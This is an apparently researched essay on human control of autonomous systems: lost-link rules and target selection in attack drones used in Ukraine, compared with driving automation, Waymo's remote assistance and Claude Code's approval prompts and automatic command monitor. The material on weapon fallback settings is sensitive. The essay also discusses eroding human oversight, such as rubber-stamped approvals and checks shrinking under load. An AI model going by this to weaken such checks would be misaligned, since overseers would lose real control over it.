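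Molloy explains that the cable's spool is heavy, which leaves less room for explosives and makes the drone less agile. The cable can also catch on trees, so pilots in the forests of Russia's Kursk region had to fly slowly, and Ukrainian soldiers shot the drones down with shotguns. In January 2026 the typical range was 15 to 25 kilometres. Molloy cites later reports of 40 to 50 kilometres, and of Russian drones reaching 65 kilometres.

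A Hornet drone has struck as far as 160 kilometres behind the front, farther than any fibre-optic cable reaches. At that distance, an army that cannot rely on its radio or satellite link must accept onboard guidance or give up many of its attacks. Within 20 kilometres, it can also use fibre-optic drones, so it can't fairly say that jamming left it no other way to attack. It may still prefer lock-on because the drones are lighter and easier to fly, or because it wants to use fewer pilots. Where civilians are nearby, a commander could use fibre-optic drones and keep lock-on for open country.

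### A homing munition or a step across the line

The argument for treating lock-on drones as ordinary homing munitions is that a person picks one target and a machine steers towards it. The Pentagon's directive classes such munitions as semi-autonomous, and armies have used them for decades. An engineer at Twist Robotics called these drones "a poor man's Javelin", after the American anti-tank missile whose gunner locks its seeker on to a tank before firing. A drone pilot with a working link can still call off the attack, which a Javelin gunner cannot do after firing.

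Artillery also involves a gap of about this length. A shell fired at a target 20 kilometres away is in the air for about a minute, and nobody can recall it if a bus drives up. A drone that follows the truck its pilot marked may well endanger fewer bystanders than a shell that lands where the truck used to be. An objection to lock-on based only on the 80-second gap would also apply to much of modern artillery.

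The opposing view rests on how the software tracks its target. A simple tracker follows a pattern of pixels and has no information about what the pattern represents. If a truck disappears behind a barn, the tracker loses it. Newer systems combine tracking with recognition, using a neural network trained on pictures of military vehicles, cars or people. This software can find the truck again when it reappears, but it can also identify a different truck as the target.

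Mex's account suggests that some drones already use recognition in this way. He told Reuters reporters Pavlov and Hunder that his guidance system had a "memory bank" trained on motorcycles, cars and other objects. If he sets a point 2 or 3 kilometres from a car during the approach, he said, the system "will already adjust to it". He probably means he can mark the car roughly from that distance and let the software centre on it. This is only a steering aid when there is one car on the road, but if three cars are close together, Mex has marked a stretch of road and the software determines which car the drone hits.

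Suppose a pilot locks on to a military van at 2 kilometres and then loses the link. The van drives behind a row of trees, and four seconds later two vans come out, one of them a baker's. If the software attacks whichever van gets the higher score, it is no longer carrying out the pilot's choice of a particular van. It is attacking a type of vehicle, which does not count as a human selection under either the Pentagon definition or the UN working definition. This change happens without anyone ordering the drone to search for new targets.

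The homing-munition view is right about a drone that follows one object and, if it loses that object, gives up or carries on to its last known position, but not about a drone that may switch to a similar object. Many models could probably do either, depending on how close a match the software requires and how long it may search. These settings matter more for classification than the lock distance or whether a brochure mentions AI, but manufacturers seldom publish them. The maker of the Hornet would not discuss the drone's piloting system with reporters, according to an article carried by Modern Ghana.

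An army could cheaply test whether a drone stays on the target its pilot chose. Testers would lock an unarmed drone on to a vehicle, cut the drone's link to the pilot, hide the vehicle behind a building and drive out another of the same model. If the drone dives at the second vehicle, the pilot's choice no longer determines what it hits.

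## Drones that look for a target after the link is lost

A drone that loses its radio link after lock-on already has a target. If it loses the link earlier, while the pilot is still flying it to the area or looking around there, it follows its lost-link rule, an instruction stored in the software before take-off. The rule has no visible effect while the link holds, but it can determine whether the weapon is partially or fully autonomous. A technician can change the rule without altering the airframe, the warhead or the written orders.

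### Six lost-link rules

The table lists the main options, starting with those that leave least to the software.

| Rule | What the drone does | Class under the Pentagon's definitions |
|---|---|---|
| Return | Flies home, or back to where it last had a signal | Unchanged, since it attacks nothing |
| Loiter | Circles and waits for the signal | Unchanged |
| Abort | Lands, crashes or destroys itself | Unchanged |
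| Go on to the selected target | Follows the object the pilot marked and hits it | Semi-autonomous |
| Go on to a fixed position | Flies to a stored location and explodes there | Semi-autonomous, if a person chose what is there |
| Search | Looks for a type of target in an area and attacks a match | Autonomous |

A drone that loiters after losing its link still needs a second rule for what to do when its battery runs down. If it circles for five minutes and then searches for a target, it is harmless while circling but becomes autonomous when the search begins.

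Image lock-on follows the fourth rule. Just Security gives the example of early versions of the Switchblade 600, an American attack drone that could pursue a selected target after losing its data link. The fifth rule requires the drone to know where it is. *When The Russians Jam, Ukraine's Best Strike Drones Navigate By Themselves* (Axe, 2026) reports that Ukraine's special operations forces plan for occasional losses of contact by using drones with a downward-looking camera, which compares the ground with stored images. Such a drone can reach a warehouse without a pilot or a satellite signal, but if it is sent to where a truck was parked an hour ago, it will hit that spot regardless of what is there now.

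The threshold lies between the fifth rule and the sixth, but changing the search radius alone can move a drone across it. A drone that flies at 25 metres per second with a camera covering a strip 200 metres wide can search a circle with a radius of 500 metres in about two and a half minutes. If the pilot had just been watching a truck there, the drone is arguably still looking for that truck. With a radius of 2 kilometres, the search takes about 42 minutes, and the drone is looking for anything that resembles a truck.

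Another setting determines how long the radio must be silent before the fallback starts. A drone that loses its signal behind a hill for five seconds would start its fallback if the limit were two seconds, but not if it were thirty. An enemy can also trigger the fallback by jamming the radio. If the fallback is to search for a target, Russian jamming turns a piloted Ukrainian drone into an autonomous one, and Ukrainian jamming does the same to a Russian drone. The Pentagon's 2012 directive required designers to prevent this in semi-autonomous drones, but the current version lacks that clause.

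### When the fallback becomes the usual case

If a drone loses its link before the pilot has decided on a target in, hypothetically, 60 per cent of sorties, a system that its owners describe as human-controlled is under human control in only the other 40 per cent. When the drone is programmed to return or abort, the sorties that lose the link are wasted, but a person has chosen every target it attacks. If it is programmed to search for a target instead, the software chooses some of the targets.

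The number depends on how often a searching drone finds a target. The next table is based on 100 hypothetical sorties in which every pilot who keeps the link attacks a target, as do half of the searching drones.

| Sorties that lose the link before a decision | Attacks on a pilot's target | Attacks on a target the software found | Software's share of attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 10 | 11% |
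| 60 | 40 | 30 | 43% |
| 90 | 10 | 45 | 82% |
| 100 | 0 | 50 | 100% |

Averages would also not show where drones lose the link. Armies put their jammers next to what they most want to protect, so a drone that loses the link on 20 per cent of all flights might lose it on nearly every flight towards a headquarters.

Neither army publishes how often its drones lose contact, and the available figures give only an upper limit. CSIS reports that highly skilled pilots succeed in 30 to 50 per cent of missions with ordinary FPV drones. They therefore cannot lose the link before a decision in more than 50 to 70 per cent of missions, and the true rate must be lower, because nets, gunfire, faulty batteries and pilots' mistakes cause some of the failures. A rate of 60 per cent is conceivable for a skilled crew on a bad stretch of front but looks high as an average. CSIS puts the success rate for drones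 without autonomous navigation in general at around 10 to 20 per cent, which gives a limit of 80 to 90 per cent, too high to be informative.

The last row of the table describes a drone with no radio. An engineer who expects the link to fail on most flights may decide that the modem isn't worth its weight. Russian engineers seem to have made this choice with the V2U, which Ukrainian intelligence describes as choosing its own targets. According to CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, the V2Us that Ukraine intercepted in June and July 2025 contained modems for the mobile phone network, but those from October and November had no means of outside communication, which left autonomous operation, previously a fallback, as their only mode.

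### Why searching is harder than following

A tracker has to find the same object again a fraction of a second later, while software that searches has to recognise a tank it has never seen, possibly under snow or a net, and leave everything else alone. An officer in Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces told Euromaidan Press that in tests, AI-assisted drones regularly missed targets that good pilots spotted, including tanks in fields, although engineers had trained the software on such footage. The head of Lancelot Systems, a German company that works with Ukraine, said its model identified Russian vehicles with more than 80 per cent certainty. That figure was an on-screen score in the company's own demonstration, and it doesn't measure how often the model is right in combat.

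Mistaken matches endanger bystanders more than misses do, and their number depends heavily on where the drone searches. Suppose the software recognises 80 per cent of military vehicles and mistakes 5 per cent of civilian ones for military. On a road with 10 military and 90 civilian vehicles, it will match about eight military vehicles and four or five civilian ones, so more than a third of its matches will be civilian. On a road with 90 military and 10 civilian vehicles, fewer than 1 in 100 matches will be civilian. The commander's choice of search area may therefore affect who dies more than improvements to the software do.

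Recognition can also make a weapon safer. A drone on its way to a fixed position could check whether the expected truck is still there, and abort if it detects a bus instead. In *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer, 2026), some experts argue more broadly that future weapons should be required to have AI, because shells and unguided bombs can't detect what they will hit. This argument holds for software that can only call off an attack on a place that people chose, but not for software that looks for something else to attack, although both may use the same camera, computer and neural network.

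### The Harpy and the Kargu-2

The oldest clear case, Israel's radar-hunting Harpy, searches for targets from the start, so it needs no rule for a lost link. It dates from the early 1990s, and Just Security describes it as arguably autonomous under the Pentagon's technical definition. Its known design shows that armies have long been able to buy a weapon that picks its own targets, as long as those targets emit radar signals. The design provides very little evidence about whether a camera drone can tell an army truck from a civilian van.

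The Kargu-2, a small Turkish drone, became famous because of a few lines in a 2021 report by a United Nations panel on the war in Libya. The panel described drones hunting supply convoys and retreating fighters, and called the Kargu-2 a lethal autonomous weapon, programmed to attack without a data link to its operator. Some analysts concluded that a fully autonomous weapon had attacked people for the first time. STM, the manufacturer, disputes this and says a human operator carries out the drone's precision strikes from start to finish.

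The panel's wording supports a weaker claim than the headlines that followed. It describes how the drones were programmed, but does not identify an attack in which a Kargu-2 chose the victim without an operator. A drone attacking without a data link could also be finishing a dive at a target that someone had marked. STM has an obvious interest in its denial, but it is in a position to know what its software can do. Without flight logs or video from the drones, it is plausible but unproven that a Kargu-2 chose its own target.

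### Lancets and Shaheds

Russia's Lancet, an attack drone made by ZALA Aero, is probably less autonomous than its reputation suggests. According to CSIS, a reconnaissance drone usually finds a target, people at a ground station select it, and the station sends the coordinates and a picture to the Lancet. One operator said that he can switch on a feature called "Ira" for the final approach, and that it then "takes over and does the job". He was describing lock-on to a target that had already been chosen.

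ZALA has also credited Lancets with hitting fast Ukrainian sea drones. Ukrainian specialists who studied the video told CSIS that the flight path looked more like a person steering than software. Video is weak evidence either way, since good tracking software and a good pilot may produce similar flight paths. Still, the specialists have reason to take Russian weapons seriously, and they thought the drone was less autonomous than ZALA implied.

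Tom's Hardware's *Russia allegedly field-testing deadly next-gen AI drone powered by Nvidia Jetson Orin* quotes Ukrainian Major General Vladyslav Klochkov, who says that the MS001, a variant of Russia's Shahed drone, has a thermal camera, identifies targets and "selects the highest-value one". The Jetson Orin is a small commercial computer that can run neural networks. Finding one alongside a camera shows that the drone could run recognition software. But the same parts can be used for navigation, or for following a target that somebody else chose, so the hardware alone does not show that the MS001 ranks targets as Klochkov describes.

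### What the wreckage of the V2U shows

Most reports on the V2U go back to two sources, Ukraine's military intelligence directorate and Serhii Beskrestnov, a radio expert who works closely with the Ukrainian military. The directorate called the ability to "autonomously search for and select targets" the drone's key feature, in a statement quoted in Hubina (2025), *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone*. Articles that repeat this statement add no independent evidence. Calibre Defence's *Russia's V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* more cautiously says that the camera and computer could make such attacks possible if engineers had trained the models effectively.

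There would be a strong case that the drone chose its own target if nobody could have steered it, its software could recognise targets, and it hit something nobody had programmed it to hit. The missing modems are good evidence that nobody could have steered it, at least for the later version. As for recognising targets, CSIS reports that the V2U runs YOLOv5, a freely available network for finding objects in pictures. CSIS also says the drone recognises vehicles and people by contrast, shape and motion rather than by sorting them into classes, which is puzzling because YOLOv5 normally labels each object it finds with a class.

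The third finding rests mainly on a strike in May 2025 on the village of Velykyi Burluk. In Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025), Beskrestnov describes seven V2Us that apparently detected vehicles near a parcel depot and people at a market, formed a circle and then dived at them. CSIS treats this as a group of drones abandoning its planned mission on its own. But V2Us still had modems at the time, which let an operator fly them manually over the phone network, so a person may have seen the vehicles and led the attack. If the drones chose the targets, they either misidentified civilians as soldiers or had instructions to attack civilian vehicles, which both armies use.

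The best-known example of the V2U choosing targets dates from a period when a person could have chosen them. Later wreckage provides the best evidence that the drone was operating without that possibility. CSIS's judgment that Russia has "likely" fielded a fully autonomous drone therefore seems about right. It matters more because of the number of drones involved. By Beskrestnov's estimate, Russia was already launching 30 to 50 V2Us a day in mid-May 2025 and using the flights to train the software.

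### A petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026, a Russian Molniya, a cheap drone made of foam and plywood, killed a 19-year-old student and two men in the city of Zaporizhzhia. Earlier Molniyas had a simple tracker that followed whatever the operator had locked on to. According to Kramer, this one was a new kind, programmed by people to fly to a particular petrol station and then pick its exact target there, probably the propane tanks.

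The evidence is better than for any earlier case. Investigators found Jetson Orin computers and cameras in the drones but no antennas, and the group of about six that included the fatal drone sent no radio signals. The memory was not encrypted, so Ukrainian experts could examine the stored terrain images and code for recognising targets such as propane tanks. Nvidia, which makes the Jetson Orin, confirmed from photographs that the computers were genuine. However, Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of the investigation, notes that the published pictures do not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. Reporters saw the remains of two other drones.

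Headlines such as Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) claim more than these facts establish. People chose the petrol station. If the software could only choose between a pump and a tank on that site, it picked an aim point on a target that a person had selected, and the drone might count as semi-autonomous under the Pentagon's definition, like a missile that nobody can call back after launch. If it would have attacked a similar tank anywhere along its route, it was autonomous. The code that Ukraine recovered could settle this, because it should show where the drone was allowed to look and what it was looking for.

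The three people died because the drone hit a wall on its way to the petrol station, not because a machine took them for a target. A pilot with a working link might have pulled up, but the crew's decision to send explosives to a petrol station in a city had already put people there in danger. Ukrainian commanders say Russia has been testing such drones against petrol stations and military recruitment centres in Zaporizhzhia since May 2026.

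### Ukraine's own experiments

In Operation Spiderweb, in June 2025, Ukraine attacked airfields deep inside Russia with quadcopters. Just Security reports that operators selected the final targets on their screens, and that the drones could identify and rank targets and keep adjusting their flight after losing the signal. This supports the view that the drones were set to continue to an already selected target if the link failed. Showing that they could also select targets without an operator would require evidence that some lost contact before anyone had selected an aircraft and still attacked, and no such evidence is public. A researcher at the Institute for the Study of War told Euromaidan Press that Russia later repainted its aircraft and put tyres on them so that they would not match stored images.

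Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer, says that in mid-2024 ten drones near the town of Chasiv Yar cut their own communications, searched for Russian soldiers in a "Terminator mode" and killed some of them. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) notes that Kyiv has not confirmed this and is unlikely to. The account is weak evidence by itself because it became public two years later and its only source works in the drone business.

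Mykhailo Fedorov is a more authoritative source. In July 2026, shortly after losing his post as defence minister, he said that Ukraine had carried out strikes on Russian-occupied Crimea with a drone that chooses targets without a radio connection to a pilot. Kramer (2026) reports in *Political Turmoil Will Not Derail Killer Robot Program, Ousted Minister Says* that Fedorov described these strikes as tests and said the weapon was not in mass production. Fedorov was considering joining a company that works on such technology, which gave him a reason to make it sound promising. But he had run the ministry, and his statement is hard to reconcile with his government's official position. Meduza knew of no reported deaths from the Crimean tests.

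The next table matches each case to the lost-link behaviour that the evidence best supports.

| Weapon | Main source | Best-supported behaviour without a link | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harpy | Known design | Searches for radars | Strong |
| Kargu-2 in Libya | UN panel, disputed by the maker | Unclear | Weak |
| Lancet | An operator, video | Goes on to the selected target | Fairly strong |
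| Shahed MS001 | A Ukrainian general | Unclear; search claimed | Weak |
| V2U, late 2025 | Wreckage, Ukrainian intelligence | Searches | Moderate |
| Molniya, July 2026 | Wreckage and code | Goes to a fixed site and picks an object there | Fairly strong |
| Spiderweb drones | Accounts of the operation | Go on to the selected target | Fairly strong |
| Drone tested in Crimea | A former defence minister | Searches | Moderate |

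### Two meanings of "fully autonomous"

*Defining Autonomy*, a CSIS paper published in the summer of 2026, states that "no one has fielded true end-to-end edge autonomy", meaning autonomy on board the drone. In the next sentence, it calls Russia's V2U "fully autonomous", and it later says that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems.

The first statement uses a demanding standard, under which an operator would give the drone a goal and the drone would plan its own route, navigate without satellites, find and identify the target, and choose how to strike. The V2U may do several of these things, but people still appear to plan its mission and load its maps. The second statement fits the Pentagon's narrower test of selecting and engaging targets, which a drone can meet without planning anything. The Harpy met that test three decades ago, so the claim that nobody has fielded full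 autonomy can be true only under the demanding standard.

That reading removes most of the contradiction, though CSIS could have avoided it by not calling a weapon "fully autonomous" when it falls short of CSIS's own standard. The same ambiguity affects an April 2026 report by Euromaidan Press, which concluded from more than a dozen interviews that fully autonomous weapons did not exist yet. One interviewee, a drone developer with Ukraine's National Guard, said that both sides already had the capability but did not use it widely. He expected adoption to grow over the following 18 months. It is still easy to defend the claim that nobody has made such weapons reliable, but after Fedorov's statement and the Zaporizhzhia wreckage, it is no longer easy to defend the claim that nobody has used them.

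### What Ukrainian officials say about human approval

Officially, Ukraine does not field weapons that select and engage targets without a person. According to Small Wars Journal, Ukraine also prohibits AI in the final stage of an interception. That can hardly be meant literally, because the defence ministry promotes interceptors that steer themselves into Russian drones. In practice, units seem to follow the rule that a person approves the target and software may do the rest. *Ukraine wants an AI-driven army*, a Euromaidan Press article on the military's new AI centre, summarises the position as "humans still pull the trigger".

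New products mostly fit that description. The P1-SUN Long, an interceptor presented in June 2026, can detect an aircraft or drone by itself at up to 800 metres, but it locks on and attacks only after an operator confirms, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine unveils long-range AI interceptor drone, NYT reports* (2026). This is consent mode, provided that the drone does not attack if the link fails before the operator confirms.

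Some of the country's leaders do not expect the rule to last. Fedorov told Kramer that autonomous systems that attack targets would come after remotely piloted drones, followed by autonomous drones fighting each other. While still minister, he called autonomous weapons "the new nuclear weapons" in an earlier interview quoted in RazomUA's *Fedorov khoche shchob frontova kil zona sporozhnila vid lyudey*. In October, Kakissis (2026) reported in *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* that President Zelensky had warned that AI could lead battlefield decisions as soon as 2027. Colonel Serhiy Minaiev, who commands the air defences of Zaporizhzhia, told Kramer that this has already happened on the Russian side: "Machines are making decisions to strike."

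The official position and Fedorov's account of Crimea are compatible only if testing a weapon in combat does not count as fielding it. Under the Pentagon's directive it would count, because the operational use of a prototype is fielding. Ukraine has no such rule, and its officials can truthfully say that people approve the strikes of nearly all its drones even while engineers test one that has no radio. A person can approve that drone's strike only before launch, possibly before anyone has seen the vehicle or building it will hit.

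## The same problem in cars and software agents

Neither army fighting in Ukraine publishes how long a person looks at a target before approving a strike. Much better records exist for drivers whose cars steer themselves and programmers whose software writes and runs code. Like a weapon's crew, these drivers and programmers have to catch the mistakes of a machine that is usually right.

### What the levels of driving automation measure

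SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), an engineering standard better known as J3016, defines six levels based on what the person and the system each have to do.

| Level | Who drives | Who must deal with a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The person, perhaps with warnings or emergency braking | The person |
| 1 | The person, with help in either steering or speed | The person |
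| 2 | The system steers and controls speed while the person watches the road | The person, without waiting for a prompt |
| 3 | The system, in certain conditions | The person, when the system asks |
| 4 | The system, in certain conditions | The system |
| 5 | The system, wherever a person could drive | The system |

The "certain conditions" are the feature's operational design domain, for example motorways in good weather at up to 60 km/h. If a trip cannot continue, the car should reach a "minimal risk condition", usually by stopping somewhere safe. At Level 4 the system must do this by itself.

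At Level 3 the person in the driver's seat is a "fallback-ready user", who may look away from the road but must be ready to resume driving. According to Simmons Wavelength's *Level of Driving Automation*, a summary of the standard, this person must respond in time to a request to take over, react to serious faults in the vehicle, and decide whether and how to bring it to a safe stop.

Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions* points out that the levels describe features, not whole vehicles. A car can be at Level 3 on a motorway and Level 2 in the next town, much as a Patriot battery changes mode during a shift. The levels also depend on how a feature is designed to be used. SAE International's *J3016* (2018) defines a person's role as the one the design expects, "not necessarily" the one they perform. A Level 2 feature therefore remains Level 2 even if the driver is asleep. The Pentagon's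 definition of a semi-autonomous weapon has the same limitation because it also rests on intended use.

### How long a driver needs to take over

According to a note in SAE International's *J3016* (2016), a Level 3 system can keep driving for "at least several seconds" after asking the person to take over. Researchers have tested in simulators whether that is long enough.

In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Eriksson and Stanton asked 26 people to take back control of a simulated car on a motorway at 70 miles an hour (113 km/h). The median driver took about four and a half seconds when only watching the road and about six seconds when reading. Times ranged from about 2 to 26 seconds. At 70 miles an hour the car covers about 190 metres in six seconds and 800 metres in 26, so a warning timed for the typical driver may come much too late for the slowest.

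These drivers faced no emergency and could take their time. In a 2019 review of 129 experiments, Zhang and colleagues found an average takeover time of just under three seconds, with shorter times in urgent situations and longer ones for people holding a phone or tablet. In a 2013 experiment by Gold and colleagues, drivers given five seconds' warning of an obstacle decided sooner than those given seven, but generally drove worse afterwards. Takeover time mainly measures how quickly drivers put a hand on the wheel, which takes less time than understanding the traffic.

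### Drivers who did not brake

At Level 2, the driver is supposed to watch the road throughout and notice, without a warning, when the system is about to make a mistake. An air defence operator in veto mode has a similar task.

The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), examined how well this worked with Tesla's Autopilot. Its *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) covers 956 crashes up to August 2023 in which Autopilot was initially suspected. In 211 of them, the front of the Tesla hit something in its path, and 13 of those 211 crashes were fatal.

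For 109 of the frontal crashes, investigators could work out how long an attentive driver would have been able to see the hazard. It would have been visible for at least five seconds in 59 cases, including 19 in which it would have been visible for at least ten. In a set of 135 incidents where the data showed how the driver responded, 82 per cent of drivers either did not brake or braked less than a second before impact. These drivers had satisfied Tesla's checks on whether they were paying attention, so a hand on the wheel, like an approval in a weapons battery's log, was poor evidence that anyone was supervising.

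Some drivers were also wrong about which mode the car was in. In 55 crashes, they appeared to have accidentally switched off the automatic steering while the cruise control stayed on. In 43 of these, the car crashed less than five seconds later. The Patriot officer who ordered launchers to ready in 2003 made a similar mistake about an automatic mode.

NHTSA put much of the blame on the design. When a driver tried to adjust the steering, Autopilot resisted and then switched its own steering off, whereas the competing systems NHTSA tested let the driver steer and then resumed. NHTSA called Tesla an outlier for combining a weak check on attention with a system that put few limits on its use. Tesla recalled the affected cars in December 2023 to strengthen the warnings and, according to NHTSA, to reduce confusion about modes.

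Like inquiries into friendly fire, the investigation misses cases where supervision worked, because a driver who brakes in time does not appear in a crash file. NHTSA also could not calculate a reliable crash rate, because Tesla received data mostly for crashes that set off an airbag or similar device, and only about 18 per cent of crashes reported to the police set off an airbag. The findings therefore show how supervision fails, even when the driver has several seconds to react, but not how often it fails.

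### Level 3 retreats while driverless cars spread

Level 3 automated driving became less available in Europe in early 2026. BMW dropped its system from the new 7 Series, and Mercedes-Benz paused its own, according to electrive's *Following Mercedes, BMW also abandons Level 3 automated driving* (2026). BMW had charged €6,000 for its system, which worked only on motorways with separated lanes and at up to 60 km/h, heise online's *Autonomous Driving* reports. Mercedes' version worked at up to 95 km/h.

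Both companies gave weak demand as a reason. S&P Global (2026) adds that the systems regularly switched themselves off, which disappointed customers. A consultancy note, TechInsights' *BMW's L3 Retreat* (2026), argues that BMW had managed but not solved the problem of handing control back to the driver. Other companies still expect to succeed. Volkswagen has begun testing in China and aims to be ready in 2027 (Lambert, *Volkswagen gets L3 autonomous driving test permit in China, eyes 2027*, 2026). General Motors plans to start with a 2028 Cadillac.

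Mercedes now sells a Level 2 system that can drive much of a trip from door to door. It works in more places than before, but the driver has to watch the road the whole time. The driver's formal role has grown even though there is less to do at the wheel, and the Autopilot crashes give little reason to think that people are good at watching the road while the car drives.

Driverless taxis avoid the handover because they have no driver. According to *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026), Waymo, Google's sister company, was operating in 13 American metropolitan areas by September 2026. Its cars carry passengers on more than half a million trips a week.

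These cars still make mistakes that most people would avoid. *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions* (Popa, 2026) describes three Waymo cars driving into a closed construction area near Burlingame on 5 November. The next day, another tried to pass police cars that were holding back traffic. On 11 November, California barred the company's driverless cars from freeways but let them stay on ordinary streets, in effect reducing their operational design domain. The state could act within a week because the incidents happened on public roads, one of them in front of police. A foreign government, or even a legislature at home, would find it much harder to learn that a weapon had operated outside its limits.

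### Remote staff who help when a car asks

When a driverless car meets something ambiguous, such as an unusual road closure, it can send a request to remote staff, who look at the scene and offer advice. In February 2026 Edward Markey, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, asked seven companies how this works. His office's report, *Remote Back Seat Operators*, found that all seven refused to disclose how often their staff step in.

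The figures in Waymo's reply to Markey put a rough upper limit on the human attention each trip receives. About 70 remote agents were on duty at any time for more than 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 cars. That is 11,760 agent-hours a week. Waymo reported 400,000 weekly trips at the time, so agents could give each trip an average of at most 106 seconds, and the true figure must be lower because they also wait for work. The cars therefore do nearly all the driving without help, though a few seconds of advice can still decide what happens at a difficult junction.

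One agent can serve so many cars because nobody has to watch them continuously. Waymo says its car keeps driving while it waits and usually resolves its question before an agent answers. If contact fails, the car looks for a safe place to pull over, which in drone terms is a lost-link rule to abort. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, gives a similar account. Unlike the others, Tesla lets its staff drive a car remotely as a last resort, at up to 10 miles an hour.

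The companies also told Markey that their cars would reject unsafe advice. His office doubts this because federal crash investigators found that a Waymo car had illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after a remote agent gave it wrong information. This case shows that a car can act on bad advice, though not how often that happens. It also illustrates Koopman's (2026) argument, in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, that what matters is the safety of the car and the remote assistant in combination.

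A power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 tested the arrangement. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 junctions with dead traffic lights that day. The cars could treat these as four-way stops but sometimes sent a request for a person to confirm. So many requests came at once that a backlog formed, and the delayed answers added to the traffic jams. Even if every crossing had taken a human agent ten seconds, 70 agents could have dealt with them all in about 17 minutes. The backlog formed because the requests bunched together, as rockets do in a saturation attack.

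Waymo responded by giving the cars more information about power cuts so that they would need to request confirmation less often. The company said it had introduced the confirmations out of caution in its early days and was now adjusting them to its larger scale. This may well be sensible, since the cars already had a rule for dead traffic lights. It also shows how a human check can shrink because too few people are available to perform it. Waymo announced the change, so it was not drift in the sense used for weapons, but an army with overloaded operators would face the same pressure and might reduce its checks without telling anyone.

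### Why programmers stop reading the prompts

A coding agent is an AI system that can edit files and run commands on a programmer's computer. Claude Code, made by the AI company Anthropic, originally ran in consent mode by default, meaning it asked for permission before each edit or command.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people used these settings. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, while those with around 750 sessions did so in over 40 per cent. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest 0.1 per cent of uninterrupted stretches of work grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes, while the median stayed at about 45 seconds.

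Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users who kept the prompts approved 97 per cent of them. That could be reasonable, since most commands are harmless, so the company also ran an experiment. It paid 1,053 testers to work on a coding task and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6 per cent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more earlier prompts.

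An automatic check, in which another AI program reviews each command, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands. Testers caught only six that it missed, so using both would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent, hardly enough to justify dozens of interruptions a day. In August 2026 Anthropic made the automatic check the default for most individual and team subscribers.

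Anthropic had an interest in this result, because agents that need fewer approvals are more useful and easier to sell. The testers also worked in an artificial environment where a wrong click could not damage anything of theirs, so programmers protecting their own files might do better. But the artificial setting is a weaker explanation for the drop from 17 to 5 per cent, because both figures came from that setting. The drop also fits the automation bias that Cummings and her colleagues described in drone simulations. If 20 targets in a list of 200 were wrong, an officer who caught 5 per cent of the errors would stop one wrong strike and approve 19.

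### Fewer approvals and more interruptions

Experienced users of Claude Code approved fewer actions one by one than new users did, but they interrupted the agent more often. They stopped it in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with about 5 per cent for new users, where a turn is the work the agent does between one instruction and the next. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving every step to watching the work and stepping in when it goes wrong. The company argues that good oversight means being in a position to intervene when it matters.

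That is plausible, and another of its figures supports it. Users rejected 39 per cent of the plans the agent showed them before starting work, compared with 3 per cent of individual permission requests. Many of those rejections were probably about taste rather than danger. Still, people evidently engage with decisions large enough to have an opinion about, and a programmer who reads one plan carefully may supervise better than one who approves 80 separate requests.

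The interruption rate is weaker evidence than it first appears. The Decoder, a technology news site, summarised the same data as showing that experienced users "don't intervene much more often", and they left about 91 per cent of turns alone. The rate would probably rise somewhat even if users paid no closer attention, because a user who has turned off the prompts has to interrupt the agent to object. Many interruptions also had little to do with safety. In 17 per cent of them the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7 per cent the user already had enough help. Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 in late 2025, while the agent succeeded twice as often on their hardest tasks. A low rate can therefore result from either neglect or better software.

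Independent fieldwork supports a more cautious view. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), based on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, distinguishes setting an agent's task and permissions beforehand, monitoring it during the work, and auditing the results afterwards. It finds that all three are necessary but limited. Someone who interrupts an agent when needed, instead of approving its actions beforehand, relies mostly on monitoring. That works only if they are watching when the agent makes a mistake and can stop it before it does harm, and few people will watch a screen for 45 minutes in case a mistake occurs.

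### What carries over to weapons

The findings about people probably apply to weapon crews. Drivers failed to react to hazards that had been visible for five seconds or more, and testers approved dangerous commands they had been asked to review, though neither group was under fire. Soldiers have more training and more at stake, and the West Point cadets resisted bad advice better than civilians did, but fear and fatigue make mistakes more likely. A consent switch may not be enough to make an operator read the hundredth prompt.

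The remedies carry over less well, because they depend on what happens when nobody decides.

| Machine | If nobody decides in time | Can someone undo a mistake? |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless car | It can usually pull over | Not after a crash |
| Coding agent | It can wait | Usually |
| Ship's missile defence in consent mode | The incoming missile may hit the ship | No |
| Attack drone without a link | It can circle, fly home or crash | Not after a strike |

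A stopped car can still cause harm. Stanford CIS, a law school research centre, noted that some robotaxis blocked others during the San Francisco power cut, and Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) warns that hundreds could stop in an earthquake or fire. But a blocked street is much less serious than a sunk ship. Air defence has no equivalent of pulling over, so the simple remedy of "stop and ask" does not work there.

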